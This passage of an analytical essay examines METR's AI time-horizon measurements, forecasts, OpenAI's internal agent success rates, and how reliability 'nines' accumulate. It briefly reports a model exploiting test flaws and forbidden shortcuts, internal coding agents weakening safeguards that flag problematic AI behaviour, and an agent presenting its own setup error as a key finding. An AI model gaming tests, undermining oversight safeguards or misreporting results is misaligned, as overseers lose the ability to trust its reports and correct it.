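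An error in the starting point has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours rather than 40, reaching 200 hours takes one more doubling, which delays the date by 3.6 months. An error in the doubling time matters more because it is multiplied by the number of doublings. A horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of work, is 5.6 doublings from 40 hours. Reaching it would take 12 months at the fast end of METR's interval for the doubling time and 28 months at the slow end.

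All of these dates are for agents that succeed half the time. If the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, as in the example above, it will need 3.3 more doublings to reach 200 hours, which would take about another year at the November rate. Few employers would leave a five-week project unchecked even with an 80% chance of success.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR is running out of tasks that the best models can't do. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and that only 14 of METR's tasks were in that range. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered this larger collection nearly saturated. Cotra counts 19 software tasks longer than eight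 hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. In May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and the November update added much longer tasks.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Noise tends to exaggerate the most extreme values, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. One of METR's attempts to correct for this cuts the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

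METR also ignores failed human attempts, which biases its time horizons downward. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, that is evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. That makes sense, because if every task is really 30% shorter than METR estimates, all the points on the chart move down together and the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the error grows with task length. This could have happened if stronger engineers tended to attempt the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether they did.

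The horizon estimate also depends on the choice of curve, and better results can sometimes lower it. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks make the logistic curve slope gently. Without them, the curve falls more steeply and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

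The worst case so far is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in 2026. It exploited flaws in the test or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same standard agent software. METR normally counts such cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the affected runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

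It isn't obvious which of these estimates is closest to the truth. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every cheating run as a failure may understate its ability. Counting these runs as successes is clearly too generous, and excluding them leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at the November rate.

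METR concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the measurement, the measurement can't also be independent evidence that the trend has held.

### How forecasts of the horizon did

Cotra published a forecast on January 14, 2026, when the longest horizon on record was Opus 4.5's five hours. If the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She allowed for the possibility that growth had sped up, and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

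Cotra retracted her forecast seven weeks later. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours in February, and she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months. She also noted that agents had completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

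If the answer is 40 hours, the January forecast was better than the March guess. Forty hours is at her 80th percentile from January. At the November rate of progress, the January median was less than three months too low, and the March guess was nearly five months too high. The year isn't over, and models newer than GPT-6 Astra may do better, but another month of growth at that rate would raise 40 hours only to about 48. METR measures public models, and the companies' unreleased ones are stronger.

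METR's staff, who had unusually good access to the data, had been more cautious. In an informal poll in late 2025, when the longest published horizon was under three hours, the 12 people who answered gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026. The ten who answered a second question gave an average of 29% for passing 32 hours. Both forecasts were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable number, which respondents thought only about 60% likely. If the 40-hour figure counts as comparable, both events happened, and the Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.50 (lower is better).

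Early in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, saw reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. The main argument was that companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The horizon did not reach eight hours by August. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and saw no very large jumps. Redwood Research published the post with a subtitle calling AGI before 2029 "substantially less likely". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

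Greenblatt gave no probability for the eight-hour scenario in that post, so it can't have a Brier score. The scenario came true with Opus 4.6, six months later than he imagined. His estimate of 135 days was close to what METR published the following January, and the speed-up he thought modest has continued.

### Will the curve stay exponential?

The main argument for assuming a constant doubling time is that it has fit the data so far. METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth (which reaches infinity at a finite date) for models from 2019 to March 2025, and the exponential fit much better than the other two. METR also rejects curves that level off, because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

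But that comparison depends on the oldest AI models. On the Time Horizon 1.1 data alone, constant exponential growth, two kinds of accelerating growth and a curve that levels off all fit about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

One argument for faster growth is that an AI would have an infinite horizon if it could do any task that a person can, however long. A constant doubling time would never make the horizon infinite, so the doublings must speed up at some point. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take 3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If each takes 5% less time, the total is 72 months. Nobody can yet measure this percentage, and a small change in it moves the date by three years. The AI Futures Project's model has the same sensitivity.

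Cotra suggests that long tasks might get easier in this way because they can be divided. A month-long project usually splits into parts, while debugging one fault is hard to share among several people. If most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to manage projects of almost any size, with some agents assigning work to others. She doubts that this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task, but she thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

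AI could also speed up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much this was happening at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the difference. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Outsiders can't check much of this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

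The time horizons don't clearly show this acceleration. In January 2026 METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was 89 days, and the November figure is about 110. If the pace had doubled after October 2025, the doubling time would probably be nearer 45 days. These figures don't refute the acceleration, because the two estimates come from different tasks and the assessment of Anthropic used a different measure of progress.

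The best argument for a slowdown is that the fast growth since 2024 may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which case it can't last. Companies could increase that kind of training tenfold only while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it is a large part, increasing it further costs as much as any other increase in training, and the doubling time might return to about seven months. The slowdown should then begin in 2026 or 2027, though METR's November estimate shows little sign of it so far.

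Another objection is that the shape of the curve depends partly on the units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units, unlike a thermometer, where each extra degree is the same amount of heat. Without such a scale, he thinks, nobody can establish that AI is improving exponentially or stalling. For example, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each METR task is for AI and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

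This weakens the evidence from 2023 and 2024, when the best models' horizons were growing through a range where longer tasks were not much harder. But it is a poor explanation for the growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes, and horizons have kept doubling about every four months on tasks where extra length does add difficulty.

The next year should settle part of the dispute. From 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would grow in a year to about 130 hours if it went back to doubling every seven months, about 400 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and about 580 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. METR could probably tell 130 hours from 400 if its new tasks are long enough. It would be very unlikely to tell 400 from 580, because the intervals around its estimates have usually spanned at least a factor of two in each direction.

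## Does success on long benchmark tasks carry over to unsupervised work?

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week comes from self-contained tasks with clear instructions. Agents already spend days on some real projects of this kind with little supervision. But on research tasks from OpenAI's own staff, agents working alone still fail more often than they succeed once a task would take a person more than about two hours.

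### Work that a computer can check

The largest example so far is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If all of them ran the whole time, that is about a century of agent time. A program has checked each step of the proof, so people can trust the result without following it, once they confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

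Accounts differ on how much people directed the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied a key idea and the agents carried it out, which would make this a smaller step toward unsupervised research than it looks.

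*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project closer to ordinary employment. With one engineer supervising, Anthropic's Claude took 11 days to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had roughly 535,000 lines of code. Reading that much at 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for code review, would take about 27 working weeks, so the engineer can't have checked most of it by eye. Translation suits this kind of supervision unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do, and automated tests can compare the two.

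Both are verifiable tasks, meaning a computer can quickly check whether the work succeeded. Without such a check, even mathematics needs more human attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released a batch of results from an internal model, with formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts, because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. A proof checker would normally catch a sign error, so the faulty argument presumably had no formal version.

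### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The most detailed public data on messier work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. It estimates how often agents complete, without human intervention, the tasks researchers give them. The table's figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | Period | Success without human intervention |
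|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March | 23% |
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August 1 to October 18 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models and serves them to users | August 1 to October 18 | 25% |

OpenAI explained its basic method in a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier reviews the agents' sessions, estimates how long each task would take a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably overstates the agents' success, since a task with an unclear outcome is more likely to call for judgment. The November figures use an updated method.

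An agent's success rate depends heavily on whether it includes tasks in which a human intervened. In September OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Including those tasks would therefore have more than doubled the unaided success rate. Even the unaided rate can include supervised work, because a researcher may read the result before using it.

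OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not come entirely from better models. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. If researchers who had delegated only serving-code tasks switched to a mix with 39% monitoring tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% with no improvement in the agents.

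Some evidence suggests that the mix did move in this direction. Monitoring was one of the two kinds of work where agent use grew most notably between January and August. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would push the success rate down. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect was larger. The same problem affects any series based on what people choose to delegate, including Anthropic's figures for its own staff, because people learn what agents are good at and also get more ambitious.

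Agents that fail this often can still be very valuable. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day per researcher. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop".

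### Work that people have to judge

METR tested models' judgment directly in its November update. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Models had still made clear progress on this task. A year earlier they were "clearly below the bar", and Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

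The usual explanation is that companies train models by reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score each attempt. A program can score code or a formal proof in seconds, but it may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gives a similar reason for doubting that the recent acceleration in AI is general. The three measures on which it found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics. METR has only a few judgment tasks, so it can't yet say how fast models are improving on them.

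Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that these newer models didn't meet the employee standard either, although they had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

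An agent that scores 65% can still leave a person with more than a third of the work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed it. To catch the error, a person would have to check how the experiment was set up, which is much of the work that delegation was supposed to save.

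Epoch's scores also understate progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once models can do it, the average score may stay low even as people hand more work to models.

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and about eight months later Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. The success rate therefore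 doubled every three months, slightly faster than METR's horizons. A percentage can't keep doubling for long, and better supporting software explains part of the gain. Still, agents started from a much lower level on these projects and then improved quickly, which is evidence against the view that they are improving only on easily checked work.

### Is the benchmark horizon 33 times too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap by comparing extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

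Each factor is a model's estimated METR horizon divided by the length of task on which agents inside the company succeed 80% of the time. Naam estimates the horizon from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about nine minutes for Google and an adjusted 16 minutes for OpenAI. The corresponding benchmark horizons are about six and nine hours. Naam also makes a harsher comparison with the frontier of AI on September 1, which he puts at 26.7 hours, giving factors of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google.

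OpenAI's 16 minutes is easy to reproduce roughly from the October success rates. Take the middle of the two-to-four-hour band as 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band as 5.7 hours. METR's logistic curve passes through 46% and 35% at those lengths if its steepness β is 0.66 and the 50% horizon is 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is then

2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.66) ≈ 0.27 hours, or 16 minutes.

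This calculation is fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of a few minutes. The 80% horizon would be 36 minutes if the success rate on the longer tasks were 30% instead of 35%, and only two minutes if it were 40%. An agent that did better on the longer tasks would get a shorter horizon, because the curve would be flatter. Data on shorter tasks would make the estimate more reliable. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI varies little among METR's tasks of less than 30 minutes. If the same is true of OpenAI's tasks, horizons of nine, 16 and 30 minutes may represent nearly the same ability, even though they would give very different values for Naam's factor.

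The 50% horizon varies much less, staying between 1.8 and 2.4 hours in all three versions of the calculation. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, which is about 18 times as long, if OpenAI's researchers were mostly using that model in October.

The choice of success rate also affects how fast the agents seem to improve. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the extrapolations predict. The same rough calculation also gives slow growth at 80%, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But it gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. That growth is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but still substantial. Naam has a good reason to prefer 80%, since few people would leave an agent unsupervised if it failed half the time. However, OpenAI's figures for long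 tasks provide little information about the 80% level.

Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the capabilities index may be a poor measure for this purpose. This objection has some merit. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the overall score probably gives too long a horizon. The two-point difference between the overall and software engineering scores is half the difference between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the 18-fold gap at 50% doesn't depend on the index. Errors in METR's human times can't close it, because ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error of a plausible size would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

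Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so data from OpenAI and Google miss the frontier. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed, and he criticizes it for redacting METR's assessment. The public models give little support for a large lead. Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on software and two points behind overall, and the two tied on Epoch's office tasks. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. But "leading" there means completing most of a task under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings. An unreleased model could be much better, and the redacted parts of METR's assessment may contain the evidence that would settle the question.

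The objection about impossible tasks is the strongest. METR's tasks are meant to be solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that isn't there or to make an unworkable idea work. Suppose a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible for anyone. Success on the remaining tasks would then be 58% and 44% in the two bands, the 80% horizon would rise to 44 minutes, and Naam's factor of 33 would fall to about 12. The gap at 50% would fall from 18 to 10. Nobody has published the true share. But impossible tasks still matter to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised, because they are part of the work. The agent needs to explain that such a request can't work, as a good employee would, because a plausible but wrong answer does more harm than an ordinary failure.

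Allowing for all this, a gap of ten to twenty times seems better supported than 33 or 41. That is still a large gap. Horizons would take about a year to grow that much at the rate of progress METR estimates, and longer at the slower rate inside OpenAI.

### Handing over a week of work

If the curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures continued to 40 hours, agents would complete about 13% of week-long research tasks unaided, compared with half of METR's tasks of that length. The 13% is only a rough guide because OpenAI's longest tasks were eight hours.

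Even a low success rate can justify delegation if checking is quick. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task correctly, and a person spends half an hour checking the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. The expected human time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours, a saving of nearly an hour. Without the check, the person would end up with a wrong result more than half the time. This is probably why OpenAI's researchers use agents so heavily but still supervise them.

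Now suppose the person hands over a single 40-hour task and spends four hours checking it. At 13% success, the expected human time is 4 + 0.87 × 40 = 38.8 hours, so delegation saves about one hour. At the benchmark's 50% success rate, it would save 16 hours. The real saving could be larger, because a failed attempt often contains useful parts. It could also be negative if a mistake does damage before anyone notices, whereas a failed benchmark task wastes only computing. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes.

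But most people don't spend their week on one 40-hour task. If the week divides into 13 three-hour jobs, delegating and checking each one saves about 11 hours, as long as dividing the work takes little time. An employer with a task like the Bun translation can let agents run for the whole week and rely mainly on automated tests. For most other work in late 2026, a one-week benchmark horizon justifies delegating a few hours of work at a time and reviewing the results.

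## How long does each extra "nine" of reliability take?

An agent that succeeds half the time is useful only if a person or a program checks its work. To stop checking, an employer needs a much lower failure rate. Engineers count such improvements in nines. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as when success rises from 90% to 99%, or from 99% to 99.9%.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls this process a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demonstration working 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). His team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla, or roughly 20 to 30 months per nine.

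In the same interview, Karpathy predicted a decade of agents rather than a year of agents. By "agent" he meant something like an employee or an intern, which Willison noticed is a more demanding definition than many people use. Karpathy mostly cited missing abilities. Agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer well and didn't remember what people told them. He estimated a decade by intuition, after about 15 years in AI, rather than by calculation. The problems seemed to him solvable but difficult.

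Karpathy's forecast of a decade therefore doesn't follow from the nines, though he said they reinforced his view. At Tesla's pace, an agent that was right 90% of the time in October 2025 would reach 99.9% between early 2029 and late 2030. By 2035 it would have five to seven nines, far more than most office work requires. If agents do take until 2035, it will probably be because the missing abilities are hard to build, or because the work tolerates as few mistakes as driving does. Karpathy thinks this is true of serious software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He accepts that many other jobs tolerate more mistakes, and that software spreads much faster than anything physical.

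### How errors compound

An agent must be very reliable at each step to complete a long task. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing a 20-step task is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%. To complete the task 99% of the time, the agent can get only about one step in 2,000 wrong.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. In his constant-hazard model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance:

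S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If the 50% horizon, h, acts as a half-life, an agent completes half of tasks of length h, a quarter of tasks twice as long, and an eighth of tasks three times as long. The longest task it can complete with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of h, the 99% horizon about 1/69, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/693. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, such as GPT-6 Astra, could do 13-hour tasks at 80% reliability, 35-minute tasks at 99%, and 3.5-minute tasks at 99.9%.

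In this model, the 99.9% horizon is a tenth of the 99% horizon, so adding a nine on tasks of a given length requires h to grow tenfold, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated, each nine takes 12 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, it takes 23. If the doubling time stays constant, every nine takes equally long, which matches Karpathy's rule.

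### The gap in METR's data

METR's results don't fit the constant-hazard model well. If agents failed at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* uses METR's data file to list both horizons for six AI models. The last two columns compare them with the constant-hazard model.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
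|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 5.6 hours |

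All six models do worse on short tasks than their 50% horizons would lead one to expect.

Ord gave up the constant-hazard model in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts another researcher's re-analysis of METR's data, which lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. The formula becomes

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the original model when k is 1. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and k hardly changed as the AI models improved. With k at 0.6, the 50% horizon is 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which is in line with the table.

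This small change in the formula makes a huge difference at high reliability. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon:

| Success rate | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Declining hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

The three-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the declining-hazard formula and, according to Ord, gives 99% horizons 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the declining-hazard formula because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

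Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from METR's method. Failures on very easy tasks widen the gap by flattening the fitted curve, as do errors in the human completion times for the strongest models. When METR adjusted Opus 4.6's results for errors in the human times and tried several curves, the ratio between the two horizons fell from about 10 to between 5 and 6. That is still well above 3.1, so the gap is probably real, but smaller than in Opus 4.6's unadjusted results.

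It is less clear that an agent's risk of failing falls as it works through a task. METR's fit uses only the length of each task and whether the agent passed, so it can't show when the agent went wrong. A declining failure rate could also arise because some tasks suit agents much better than others.

Suppose an agent does two equally common kinds of work and fails at a constant rate on each, with a half-life of one hour on one kind and 100 hours on the other. Across both kinds, its 50% horizon is 4.9 hours and its 80% horizon is about 44 minutes, almost the same as Opus 4.5's. GPT-5's results near its horizon fit this explanation, because it either always solved or always failed most of those tasks.

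The right explanation matters to employers because it determines how much they can gain by sorting tasks. In the example, the agent's 99% horizon is under two minutes on a random mix of tasks, but nearly an hour and a half on the kind it is good at. An employer who can tell the two kinds apart gains as much as from more than five doublings of the horizon. If the failure rate instead falls over the course of each task, sorting doesn't bring this gain.

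### What a nine costs in months

With k at 0.6, each nine takes about 5.5 doublings instead of 3.3. That is 20 months at the recent rate of progress and 39 months at the older one. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, the next table shows when an agent would reach each success rate on tasks that take a person eight hours.

| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Constant hazard, doubling every 3.6 months | Constant hazard, every 7 months | Declining hazard, every 3.6 months | Declining hazard, every 7 months |
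|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | early 2028 | early 2029 | spring 2029 | mid-2031 |
| 99.9% | early 2029 | early 2031 | late 2030 | late 2034 |

Only the slowest of these cases comes close to the decade Karpathy forecast. But the dates are for METR's self-contained tasks. On research tasks inside OpenAI, where agents' 50% horizon was about two hours in October, every date would be later by more than four doublings, which is 15 months at the faster rate and 30 at the slower.

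Two recent models allow a rough check on the pace. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had an 80% success rate on 49-minute tasks. METR's fitted curve for the early version of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, implies a success rate of about 92% on tasks of that length. The failure rate fell from 20% to about 8% in five months, and at that speed each extra nine would take about a year. But the 50% horizon doubled unusually fast between those two models, every 2.7 months, and the estimates for both are very uncertain. A year per nine is therefore nearer the optimistic end of what the data support.

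### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

A trustworthy 99% horizon would replace most of this guesswork, but measuring one would require a far larger test. In its January 2026 list of limitations, METR estimated that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, while its entire collection had 228. The estimate is reasonable because an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 298 tasks in a row. The tasks need to be diverse because similar ones could all miss the kind of problem the agent fails on.

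The tasks would also have to be almost free of mistakes. If 2% of them were broken, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon at zero.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. This is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they aren't fully independent measurements. METR also has too few tasks to measure the rare failures that separate 99% reliability from 99.9%.

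### Running the same task five times

Another way to study reliability is to repeat a task and see whether the agent gets the same result. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) did this with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds, bookings and cancellations. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24, which would have made it impossible to measure even one nine (90% reliability) on the full set.

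The consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score 0.04. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The overall reliability score also covers robustness (for instance, whether rewording a request changes the result) and how well agents predict their own success. Across models released over 24 months, this overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

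The study doesn't measure nines, so it is weaker support for Karpathy than it sounds. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated reliability from success, so an agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent. If a better model raises the success rate on a task from 0% to 50%, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0, though any employer would prefer the better model. Consistency can therefore stay flat while the failure rate falls. The finding is still bad news for unsupervised work, because a successful trial run is weak evidence that the agent will succeed on the same task tomorrow.

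The study's other results are more encouraging. The newest models broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. The most common violation was still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Catching mistakes

The calculation with 20 steps assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent errs on 5% of steps but fixes nine in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of steps are left with an error, and its chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 36% to 90%. METR's original paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

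Very long projects would be almost impossible without such repairs. Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code for the Bun project. If each line had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a fatal error that nobody could fix, the translation would have had a 0.5% chance of working. Claude presumably made errors much more often than that, and found them because it could run the tests.

A separate checker can add nines without improving the agent. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct result but also accepts one in ten wrong results. If the agent tries again whenever the checker rejects its work, 97.6% of accepted results are correct, and the agent needs only 1.2 attempts on average. If the checker accepts only one in 100 wrong results, 99.75% of accepted results are correct. Waiting for a better model to add the same nine would take a year or more.

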